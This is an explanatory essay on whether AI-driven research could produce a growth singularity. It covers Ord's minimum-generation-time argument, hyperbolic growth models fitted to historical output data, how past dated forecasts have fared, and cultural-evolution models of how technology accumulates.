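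Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) made the same argument in a post to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list. Hanson replied the next day that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that computing power would keep doubling every two years of the researchers' own time. If each doubling needed 1.5 times as much work as the last, the singularity would come after 8 years instead of 4. If it needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years and growth would be exponential, with no singularity. Chip research has historically grown by about 7 percent a year, which suggests that each doubling needed only about 15 percent more work than the last. That would delay the singularity from 4 years to 4.7, so the growing difficulty of research is a weaker objection here than the time it takes to make the chips.

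Solomonoff's original model is less abrupt. In it, a constant annual budget buys more artificial researchers instead of making existing ones faster. Computing costs halve every four years at first. Research capacity becomes infinite after about 5 to 21 years, depending on the budget, and after about 11 in his main example. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually indicate that the equations have broken down, but he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely.

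In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec examined how much computers must speed up their own improvement to produce a singularity. He found that growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but becomes infinite in finite time if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. The result is similar when he models progress as a series of machine generations, the first of which takes two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, successive generations take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take a total of 3.3 years.

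The table shows A if it starts at 1 and doubles at the end of every trip.

| Year | Every trip takes 2 years | Trips halve to a floor of 3 months | nth trip takes 2/n years | Trips halve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 8 | infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | 64 | no value |
| 10 | 32 | 540 million | 5 × 10^24 | no value |

At the end of year 3, the three right-hand columns are identical. Only the last is singular.

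Discoveries also arrive irregularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models ideas that arrive at random, with an average wait that shrinks by a constant factor after each idea. If the average wait starts at 2 years and halves each time, the expected time to the singularity is again 4 years, but with a standard deviation of 2.3 years. After five ideas, the expected remaining time is about six and a half weeks, with a standard deviation of almost four weeks. The uncertainty relative to the expected remaining time is the same as at the start, and observing more ideas would not reduce it. This model satisfies the Zeno condition only because the average wait can shrink towards zero.

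### Doubling time is a different quantity

Measures of AI progress are often doubling times. A doubling time combines the duration of a trip with the gain from it:

D_n = T_n / log₂(A_n / A_(n−1))

A one-second trip that doubles A and a two-second trip that quadruples it both have a doubling time of one second. The length of a trip can differ greatly from the doubling time. *Why AI may not foom* discusses a nuclear pile in which each fission causes 1.0006 further fissions on average, so the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double.

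With AI, the doubling time could instead become shorter than the generation time. Suppose every trip takes a year and squares A, so that A grows from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, and approaches zero. The generation time is still a year, so there is no singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training by reinforcement learning.

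A finite improvement in a system can also produce an infinite measurement. If a system's success rate rises from 90 to 99 and then to 100 percent, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 100 to infinity. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still be bad at other work.

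### What keeps the generation time above zero

The delays differ greatly between parts of AI development. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a leading model takes about three months. Chip factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but they need many months to produce as many chips as already exist. Building a new factory takes years. According to Ord, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

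Some loops are much faster, such as an AI agent redesigning its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Experiments are another constraint, because testing an idea at full scale takes at least as long as a full-scale training run. Companies may also have to collect data on jobs that AI has not yet learned, though Forethought looked for data bottlenecks and doubts that they would stop progress from accelerating.

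Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect faster loops to produce technology that shortens the slower ones. They think effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software, could conceivably end up doubling every day or so. As a precedent for fast physical production, they point out that the number of fruit flies, and so of fruit fly brains, can double in days. A fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, so this is weak evidence about chip factories, but today's delays are clearly not fixed by laws of nature. Ord's argument requires only that some minimum delay remains, which is very likely true.

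None of the modellers whose equations Ord criticises seems to have published a direct reply. Forethought republished his paper in August 2026, and Ord thanks Davidson for discussions about it. Davidson had addressed part of the argument a year earlier, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimates that the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled if models didn't need retraining, and six times if they did. The extra doubling is used to train an equally capable model with half the computing, and so in half the time. Progress would still accelerate, but about 20 percent more slowly.

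That estimate assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the research. In the note, which he calls rough, Davidson also simulated AI taking over the research suddenly. With his middle settings, software reached infinity in 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if the first training run took 30 days, and in 16 months if it took 100 days.

The generation time in this model shrinks by a constant factor, so the model meets the Zeno condition and is consistent with Ord's theorem. As Ord acknowledges, Davidson does not suggest that training times could keep shrinking for ever. Davidson expects progress to reach some other limit before it becomes infinite, and he notes that retraining could slow progress much more if companies could not spread a training run over enough chips at once.

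### Explosive growth with a floor

If trips reach a minimum duration and each still multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate. Ord expects the growth rate during an intelligence explosion to climb while machines replace people and trips get shorter, level off when trips cannot get any shorter, and eventually fall as A nears some ceiling.

The height of the floor matters far more than whether there is one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate, with large uncertainty, that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient, or 40 doublings, before it reached physical limits. In Solomonoff's series of 2 years, 1 year and so on, 40 doublings would take just under 4 years without a floor. A floor of one day would add about a month. A floor of one month would raise the total to almost 7 years, and a floor of three months to almost 13. The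 gain per trip matters too. Twelve trips of three months would give the same total gain if each made software ten times more efficient.

A singular equation can also be accurate for a long time before it fails. Suppose each trip doubles A and takes 10 percent less time than the last, starting from 2 years. The equation gives a singularity after 20 years. If trips cannot get shorter than three months, it still predicts A correctly for the first 17 and a half years, during which A rises a millionfold. After that, A grows sixteenfold every year instead of becoming infinite at year 20.

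Change could be very fast without accelerating. Ord notes that if AI gave research a constant tenfold speed-up, each year would bring a decade of progress. Binder estimates that output in a fully automated economy could also grow explosively despite long construction delays.

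## Does the historical record point to another acceleration

Growth in world output has sped up at least twice, after people took up farming and again after they industrialised. If growth has been accelerating all along, equations in which output goes to infinity might describe the past as well as a future with AI. If growth was steady within each era and jumped between eras, another jump may or may not come. Researchers have fitted both patterns to estimates of output going back as far as two million years.

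### Where the ancient figures come from

Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population. DeLong (1998) combined population figures with rough incomes per person to produce a series from one million BC to 2000. He also multiplied total growth since 1800 by four, because about three quarters of world spending now goes to kinds of goods that did not exist then. He admits that this adjustment is somewhat arbitrary. It adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth when spread evenly over the two centuries.

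Most of the population figures after 10,000 BC come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 historical atlas. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes their defence of the early estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates for earlier periods are less reliable. One widely used estimate puts the population at half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC, but *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) finds that the area and population density behind it imply almost 10 million.

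### Growth as a sequence of modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took DeLong's series, replaced the oldest figures (partly with that half a million) and fitted two formulas to the resulting 54 data points. The first simply adds up several exponentials. Each grows at its own constant rate throughout, but the faster ones start so small that they make no visible difference for a long time. The second combines each new exponential, y, with the older ones, x, through the constant-elasticity formula

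Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher a makes the transition between modes more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The table gives the results from the May 2000 version.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, second formula | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
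| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The simple sum needs a 58-year mode that matches no obvious stage of history. The second formula avoids this by making the industrial transition very gradual, with an a of 0.094, compared with 2.4 for the transition to farming. Hanson finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Cultural explanations of the modes are also possible. Both formulas miss the data by less than 2 percent on average, while the best curve that goes to infinity misses by 10 percent. But we would expect his formulas to fit more closely, because each has eight adjustable numbers and the rival curve has at most three.

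He also tried a fairer test, fitting the formulas only to data from before 1900. The simple sum then predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in DeLong's series. The second formula, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth.

On this account, a new growth mode begins as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The stock of AI chips would be a natural candidate for such a sector today. However, nearly all fast-growing sectors slow down once the rest of the economy limits them, and only two or three in the historical record have gone on to determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

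Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next change will resemble earlier ones. He includes the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size every 34 million years, as a growth mode before hunting. In the second formula, the doubling time halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each change. Another such change would cut it from 6.3 years to about two weeks. The simple sum gives a doubling time between two and a half weeks and four years.

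The date of another acceleration is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson's forecasts also changed between versions. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. The May 2000 version forecasts a doubling time of weeks, and the abstract of a later version forecasts days, though it also describes the evidence as weak. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson speeds up today's 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250 and gets a week to a month. The correct result is three weeks to three months. A week to a month would be about right for a starting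 doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached.

### Growth as one accelerating curve

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a single equation to 2,000 years of world population:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

This is the equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with population y in place of A, s in place of k and 1 + B in place of r. If B is above zero, the population reaches infinity in a finite time. Doubling the population multiplies its growth rate, g, by 2^B, and the time left until it reaches infinity is 1/(B × g).

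In their fit, B was close to 1, so population doubles whenever the time left halves. From 3 billion people in 1960, with 67 years to go, the curve reaches 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010, 200 billion in late 2025 and infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the Friday the 13th date as a sign that they were joking about when this would happen. They were serious about the mechanism, in which people copy one another's innovations and a larger population has more to copy.

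Michael Kremer turned this into an economic model in 1993. His model assumes that land is fixed and that population grows whenever income rises above subsistence. If labour's exponent in production is two thirds, 1 percent better technology can support 3 percent more people. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Population's growth rate is then also proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1. Using population estimates from one million BC to 1960, Kremer put B at 1.22.

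Other researchers have applied the same equation to output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that DeLong's data correspond to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Roodman, writing at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention alters all later growth. His preferred estimate of B, from data between 10,000 BC and 2019, is 0.55, which means that doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent.

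The shocks greatly affect when output explodes. In one of 20 simulated histories, it explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it has not done so by AD 5000. But when the fitted model starts from the output of 2019, an eventual explosion is almost certain, with a median date of 2047.

To illustrate why growth accelerates, Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and adds each generation's output to all four. Each input goes from 1 to 2 to 6, while output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, because better technology multiplies the effect of having more of everything else. Like other modellers, he does not expect infinite output. He notes that his equation omits limits such as delays in adopting new technology and the depletion of natural resources. When he added depletion to a simulation, output rose steeply and then collapsed.

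### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to more people, and this link has failed. Worldwide, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after von Foerster's paper, and had halved by 2020. Unified growth theorists attribute the fall in fertility to parents choosing to have fewer, better-educated children as technology made education more valuable.

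Roodman's illustrative exponents show how much the break matters. Labour and its skills have a combined exponent of 0.6, capital has 0.3, and land, which is fixed, has 0.1. Suppose research receives a constant share of output.

- If labour and capital both grow in step with output, then Y is proportional to A × Y^0.9, and so to A^10. Technology that is 1 percent better leads to about 10 percent more research. Growth accelerates unless β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, is above 10.
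- If labour is fixed and only capital grows, Y is proportional to A × Y^0.3, and so to A^1.43. Growth then accelerates only if β is below 1.43.

Roodman puts β at about 4 for American research spending. An economy with this β accelerates in the first case and slows down in the second. Machine labour could restore the loop, because firms can build more of it when output rises. With β at 4, growth accelerates once the inputs that expand with output have a combined exponent above 0.75, so machines must take over three quarters of labour's exponent of 0.6. This calculation again assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 comes from similar reasoning.

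The restored loop could also run much faster than the old one. AI Impacts notes that the human population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without a radical change in fertility. Binder estimates that factories and robots could double in about a year. The historical value of B is therefore weak evidence about how fast an economy with machine labour would grow, even if the mechanism is the same.

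### What the early data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) accepts that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, for instance, ultimately come from a single source. A one-off change from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well as a long-run acceleration. When Garfinkel fitted the accelerating equation to population data from 10,000 BC onwards, B was not clearly above zero until he included data from about 1750.

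In their atlas, McEvedy and Jones estimate that there were 5 million people in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700. Population therefore doubled about every 980 years before AD 1 and about every 920 years from then to 1700. With a B of about 0.5, growth should have been more than three times as fast in the second period. Taken at face value, these averages fit Hanson's single farming mode much better than they fit a smoothly accelerating curve.

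Early population estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up or slowed down. A database that climate modellers use allows an error of 75 percent either way for AD 1. If the true population then was 75 percent higher than the estimate, growth roughly halved after AD 1. If it was half the estimate, growth roughly doubled.

Roodman tested his result against such errors by moving all the early figures up or down together. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a bias shared by all the early figures would matter little, but it does not test what happens if one figure is too high and the next too low. The starting date matters far more. When he started the data at one million BC, the fitted model implied a 98 percent chance that humanity would never take off.

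Even with the preferred data, the accelerating curve misses systematically. Roodman refitted the model to the data before each date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and output since 1990 has been well below the middle. Random errors would not cluster like this. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, much as Garfinkel argues.

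Roodman gives a good reason to doubt that steady growth is the more natural assumption. The standard models produce it only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. If output can affect every input, growth in these models almost always accelerates or dies away. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace, and no simple theory explains why. The steady growth of the past two centuries could be a long pause in an accelerating trend.

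Garfinkel's objection also weakens the case for the equation more than the case for another acceleration. Roodman observes that Hanson's modes, a series of separate jumps that each bring much faster growth than the last, could also lead to a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, argues that either reading undermines the assumption that growth must stay near its recent rate, but concedes there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

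The extrapolation rests on only three economic modes and the two changes between them. The third comparison, with animal brains, puts a measure of anatomy in the same series as world output. The estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks look precise only because three numbers happen to be close together. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post by Hanson, looks for further support in archaeology. If the change to farming was as smooth as the change to industry, growth should have risen gradually from about 100,000 years ago, without a sudden leap in human creativity 50,000 years ago. Recent finds, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites, fit a gradual change, but they aren't evidence for or against a fourth mode.

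More recent evidence weighs against another acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that in many countries and periods, productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent after 50 years. The finding concerns productivity, not total output, and comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, but it makes the recent record look even less like the start of an acceleration.

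### How the dated forecasts have done

The table gives the date at which each fitted curve reaches infinity, or the median date for Roodman's model. Several of these dates have now passed.

| Curve | Data up to | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, output | 1950 | Late 20th century |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | About 1960 | 13 November 2026 |
| Hanson's comparison curve, output | 2000 | 2004 |
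| Roodman, output | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, output | 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, population | 2019 | 2175 |

The world had a little over 8 billion people on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's curve had failed long before then, since it was already about 5 billion too high in 2010. The error refutes the equation as a population forecast, but not the claim that more people produce more ideas. It is well understood that the curve failed because people began responding differently to higher incomes.

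Roodman's model projects that output will become infinite two decades from now, but adding nineteen years of data moved that date back by sixteen years. His fitted curve implies growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.6 percent in 2026, whereas world output has been growing by about 3 percent a year. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3 percent, output would become infinite in 61 years, in the late 2080s. Random shocks could account for some of the shortfall, but growth has fallen below the curve for decades, which suggests that the equation no longer describes the economy.

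Hanson's forecasts are harder to score because he made so many. The projection in his paper on machine intelligence had a median date of about 2025 and required output to grow by 41 to 100 percent a year, more than ten times the actual rate. In June 1998 he forecast a faster growth mode within about 50 years, or by about 2048, but *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), from the same month, suggested that the change might take another century and a half.

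If the median date of a forecast passes without the event, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecaster gave even odds that the event would come later. Suppose that in 1998 someone thought Hanson's projection and a future with no new growth mode were equally likely. No change by 2025 had a 50 percent chance under the projection and was certain under the alternative. Since no change came by 2025, the probability of the projection falls from one half to one third.

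Under his preferred formula, if the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years and became the largest part of the economy in 2020, output should have been growing by about 5.5 percent that year, with the rate still rising. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year, or about 4.4 percent with DeLong's allowance for new goods. Growth has since been slower. This is evidence against the 6.3-year figure and against the forecast based on it, a doubling time of about two weeks. It is not evidence against the models of machine labour, because in those models growth accelerates when machines can replace workers, not at a date set by past doublings.

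## Cultural evolution as a source of technology

Kremer's model of population growth and the idea production function both assume that every new idea adds to a shared stock. Neither describes how people learn ideas from one another or how a society can lose them. Cultural evolution is change in socially learned information as people copy and keep some variants more than others. Many researchers who study it think that whole populations develop technology over many generations. If they are right, the number of machines and how they learn from one another could matter more for growth than the ability of any single machine.

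### Variation, transmission and selection

Axes are a simple example of cultural evolution. In the seventeenth century, the axes that Europeans brought to North America had a small, rounded back. Blacksmiths there made heads of slightly different shapes (variation), other smiths copied them (transmission), and the shapes that worked better became more common (selection). This produced an axe with a heavy, flat back that swung more accurately and could also drive wedges. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich report in *The cultural evolution of technology* that even this small change took at least a century.

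Genetic evolution has the same three ingredients. People get their genes once, from two parents, but they can learn from anyone at any age, choose whom to copy, and pass on improvements they worked out themselves. Culture therefore changes faster. Charles Perreault compared 573 measured changes in archaeological objects with changes in fossils. Per generation, the dimensions of pots, arrowheads and houses changed about 50 times as fast as those of teeth and jawbones.

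Richard Dawkins proposed a closer analogy with genes in 1976. He used the word "memes" for units of culture, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots, and argued that they copy themselves and compete to be copied. Memes in this strict sense are replicators, meaning discrete units that produce faithful copies, as genes do.

The standard objection is that people rarely copy ideas in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives the example of someone who eats a friend's sponge cake and then bakes a similar one. The baker has not copied the friend's recipe, but may have worked one out from the taste and a general knowledge of baking, or already known one. Ideas also lack clear lines of descent, because a person may come to believe in God after meeting many believers. An idea often makes sense only together with others, so it is hard to say where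 one meme ends and the next begins.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber concludes that culture stays stable mainly because people's minds reconstruct ideas in similar ways. In one experiment, people learned from each other in chains. Each person studied pairs of numbers and reproduced the relationship between them, and those answers became the next person's lesson. By the fifth person, every chain had settled on a rising straight line, even if the original numbers were random.

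Boyd and colleagues accept that such biases exist but doubt that they can explain technology. The Plains Indians' bow was short, flat and backed with sinew because its users hunted on horseback, and nobody is born with a tendency to make bows like that. Its makers must have learned the details accurately enough for improvements to last. Individuals do not have to copy perfectly for this to happen. In a 1998 model by Henrich and Boyd, people often misunderstand what they see but tend to adopt whatever is most common around them, and the population still preserves its techniques. Most researchers in the field therefore study cultural evolution without assuming that memes exist in the strict sense.

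A more general worry is that the theory may explain very little. The claim that successful ideas spread is uninformative without an explanation of why they succeed, and that explanation usually comes from ordinary psychology, history or engineering. The evolutionary approach is most useful where the outcome for a population is not obvious from the behaviour of its members.

### Why cheap copying is not enough

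A model by Alan Rogers has such an outcome. Nunn's *History as evolution* presents a version in which each person chooses between two actions. The right one raises their payoff by β and the wrong one lowers it by β. People can find out which is right, which lowers their payoff by κ, or copy a random member of the previous generation with no such loss. In each generation, the right action is redrawn at random with probability Δ.

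Suppose β is 10, κ is 4 and Δ is 10 percent. People who learn for themselves always earn 6. The first person to copy earns 9 on average, so copying spreads. But as it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. The share of copiers settles at

(κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

or five sixths of the population with these values. Copiers then earn 6 as well, so everybody is exactly as well off as if copying were impossible. If the environment changed often enough for Δ to reach 40 percent, nobody would copy.

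This result is surprising to anyone used to growth models, in which ideas are valuable because others can freely use one person's discovery. Boyd and colleagues point out that free copying alone does not raise average welfare in Rogers's model, because copiers add nothing to what the population knows. Copying does raise it if people can build on what they copy, or if they learn for themselves only when that is easy and copy the rest of the time. For example, making a good bow slightly better is far easier than designing one from scratch.

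### Tools that nobody could invent alone

Over enough generations, small improvements can produce tools that no individual could have designed. The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada survived winters with tailored caribou-skin clothing, snow houses, lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons with detachable heads. In 1845, the British explorer John Franklin led a large, well-equipped expedition to the same region. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that the Inuit, by contrast, had lived there for at least 700 years.

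The expedition had able people and two winters to learn, so the case is good evidence that intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a party of 129 needed far more food in one place than the Inuit, who lived in small groups.

Ships' rudders show the accumulation more directly. Medieval Mediterranean ships steered with side-mounted oars, one of which was 18 metres long and weighed 11 tonnes. Shipbuilders in the Baltic hung a rudder from the stern instead, probably combining a Norse design with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. The rudder worked badly at first because it sat in turbulent water. Over the next few centuries, builders added masts, straightened the stern and made the hull more streamlined, and the whole process took more than 500 years.

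People can also use a technique without knowing why it works. Manioc, a starchy root, releases cyanide unless cooks process it at length. The bitter taste disappears before the root is safe, and the symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal, so a cook who skipped the later steps would see no immediate harm. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give different reasons for doing so. These examples suggest that people often copy successful neighbours without understanding their methods. Most such examples come from food and traditional crafts, so they are weaker evidence about modern industry, where engineers usually know a good deal about why a design works.

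### Population size and contact

If technology accumulates in this way, larger populations should have more of it. Small groups are more likely to lose a skill by accident, for example when the best bow-maker dies without a pupil. Most pupils also end up slightly worse than their teachers, so a craft decays unless a few pupils surpass their teachers. A large population has more chances to produce such pupils. A group in contact with others can also relearn skills it has lost.

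The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks and bows when an epidemic killed everyone who knew how to make them, and migrants from Baffin Island later reintroduced them. Tasmania's tools became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from Australia, although the anthropologist Dwight Read disputes the usual explanation. Michelle Kline and Boyd compared fishing tools in ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Four of the five societies with little outside contact had fewer tools than expected for their population size, while four of the five with a lot of contact had more.

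Ten societies are a small sample, and the effect of contact on tool complexity was only marginally significant. Two other analyses, one by Mark Collard and colleagues and one by Read, found no relationship between population size and tools. Boyd and colleagues reply that both used data mostly from northern North America, where groups mixed too much to be separated into distinct populations, and that neither measured contact. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a critic can almost never rule out unmeasured contact. Tools could also affect population size, since better fishing tools feed more people.

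Experiments avoid this last problem. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and computer programs build virtual objects. Groups produced more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partially connected. A likely reason is that separate groups explore different designs before they exchange them. Individual reasoning was also important for producing innovations, so the experiment does not support the idea that a larger group can make up for a lack of individual ability.

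### A model in which technology and needs evolve together

Most models of cumulative culture make continued progress very likely because new techniques only add to the old ones. Winters and Charbonneau (2025) try to avoid this bias in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*. They simulate a society using two strings of ones and zeros, where a longer string is more complex. One string represents the society's technology. The other, called the search space, represents its needs, problems and goals. The published version, *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2026), uses the same equations, but the first string also represents norms and other culture.

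Technology is useful if it matches the needs. Effectiveness, E, is

E = 1 − d / (length of the longer string)

where d is the smallest number of single-bit changes (additions, deletions or flips) that would make the strings identical. The society's resources are

R = S·E − T·(1 − E)

where S is the length of the search space and T the length of the technology string. The first term is the benefit of meeting needs, and the second is the cost of maintaining technology that does not fit them. If the strings are equally long, the society has a surplus only when E is above one half.

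Suppose both strings are 1010, so E is 1 and R is 4. If the society takes on a new need and the search space becomes 10110, resources fall to 3.2. If it then adds the missing bit to its technology, they rise to 5. If the technology had changed before the need arose, resources would have fallen to 2.2. Useless technology therefore reduces resources more than an unmet need does. A society with a 20-bit technology string and a 10-bit search space loses resources whatever the strings contain, but with the lengths reversed it can still have a surplus.

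In every time step, the society considers one proposed change for each unit of resources. Each change is equally likely to affect either string, and equally likely to remove, flip or add a bit. The society always adopts a change that raises effectiveness. It adopts any other change with a probability of one minus the strength of selection, so if selection is 0.8, it accepts 20 percent of useless or harmful changes. The strength of selection can differ between technology and needs.

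Each run starts with two random strings of two bits and a reserve of 100 resource units. It ends after 10,000 steps, when the technology string reaches 10,000 bits, or when the society uses up its reserve. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

| Selection on technology | Selection on needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Every run collapsed |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | No run lasted 10,000 steps |
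| 0.95 | 0.05 | Sustained growth was very rare, late and slow |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Growth was more common, came earlier and accelerated |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 11.4% of runs lasted 10,000 steps, the most for any setting |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Longest average survival (3,060 steps), but strings averaged only 11 bits |

About 98 percent of runs collapsed. When selection is weak, the two strings drift apart and the society goes bankrupt. When selection is very strong, the strings match closely but hardly change, since no change can improve on a perfect match. Sustained growth needs enough random change to keep disturbing the match, and enough selection on both strings to repair it. These repairs tend to lengthen the strings, because there are more ways to add to a string than to shorten it.

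Small societies are also fragile, because one wrong bit reduces resources to zero in a pair of two-bit strings but only from 100 to 98 in a pair of 100-bit strings. Societies that survive the early stage have more resources, so they can try more changes and find useful additions more often.

The 98 percent is an average over a grid of settings, many of them unrealistic, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. It also depends on the cost formula, the reserve and the tiny starting strings. The simulated societies never meet, so they cannot recover a lost technique from their neighbours as the Polar Inuit did. The finding that growth needs selection on both technology and goals is more credible, though it too comes from a model that nobody has fitted to data.

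In the model's simulations, a new technique can make a society poorer, and its value depends on goals that also change. This is the model's main difference from an idea production function such as Jones's, in which any research effort raises technology and only the speed varies. Boyd and colleagues similarly criticize Romer's growth models because the environment in them never changes, which guarantees progress.

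However, nothing in the simulations clearly corresponds to ideas getting harder to find. A longer search space takes more work to match, but each additional bit is worth as much as the last. Economists would probably consider this assumption too optimistic.

Growth in the simulations can accelerate but cannot reach infinity in finite time. Resources never exceed the length of the search space, and each unit of resources adds at most one bit, so the combined length of the strings can at most double in each step. If effectiveness and the success rate of proposed changes stabilized, growth would be exponential, as Ord's argument about minimum generation times would predict.

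### Beliefs and the Industrial Revolution

The historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that selection among beliefs was central to the one acceleration in growth for which good records exist. *A Culture of Growth* describes how, between about 1500 and 1700, educated Europeans came to believe that people could understand nature and should use that knowledge to improve material life. Francis Bacon was the most influential advocate of this view, which competed with the older belief that the ancients already knew most of what was worth knowing.

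On Mokyr's account, the new belief prevailed in Europe partly because the continent was politically divided but intellectually connected. A thinker who offended one ruler could move to another country, while letters and printed books carried ideas across borders. Europe thus resembled the partly connected groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Scholars and craftsmen then began to exchange knowledge more regularly, and understanding why techniques worked helped improve them. In growth-model terms, the change in beliefs increased both the number of researchers and what each achieved.

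Robert Allen, another economic historian, attributes the same events to prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by using more energy paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. Prices explain why Britain came first better than a change in beliefs does, because France and the Netherlands shared that change. Mokyr replies that Britain also had unusually skilled mechanics. Critics add that several early textile machines owed little to science. This objection is serious for the first decades but weaker for the nineteenth century, when chemistry and electricity became important.

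Beliefs are also hard to measure, and historians who know that Bacon's side won may overrate its influence. Prices could have determined which machines were worth inventing, while beliefs could help explain why invention continued. Even so, the growth equations leave out Mokyr's point that research effort depends on what people think is worth knowing.

### Smarter machines or more of them

The effect of machine intelligence on growth depends partly on which of these accounts of technology is right. On one view, individual mental ability is both the main driver of progress and its main bottleneck. Machines that surpassed people at enough mental skills would remove that bottleneck, and the economy might double in months or weeks. On the opposite view, progress comes from a large system of tools, factories, instruments and shared knowledge, and minds are only one part of it. Smarter machines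 would relieve one bottleneck and leave the others, so growth would continue much as before.

History supports the collective view. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet almost all economic growth has happened since then. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, but world growth fell from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. These facts show that growth does not require better brains. They are much weaker evidence that better brains would add little, because no society has yet had them for long. In task models, superhuman arithmetic did not transform growth because people still had to do the rest of the work.

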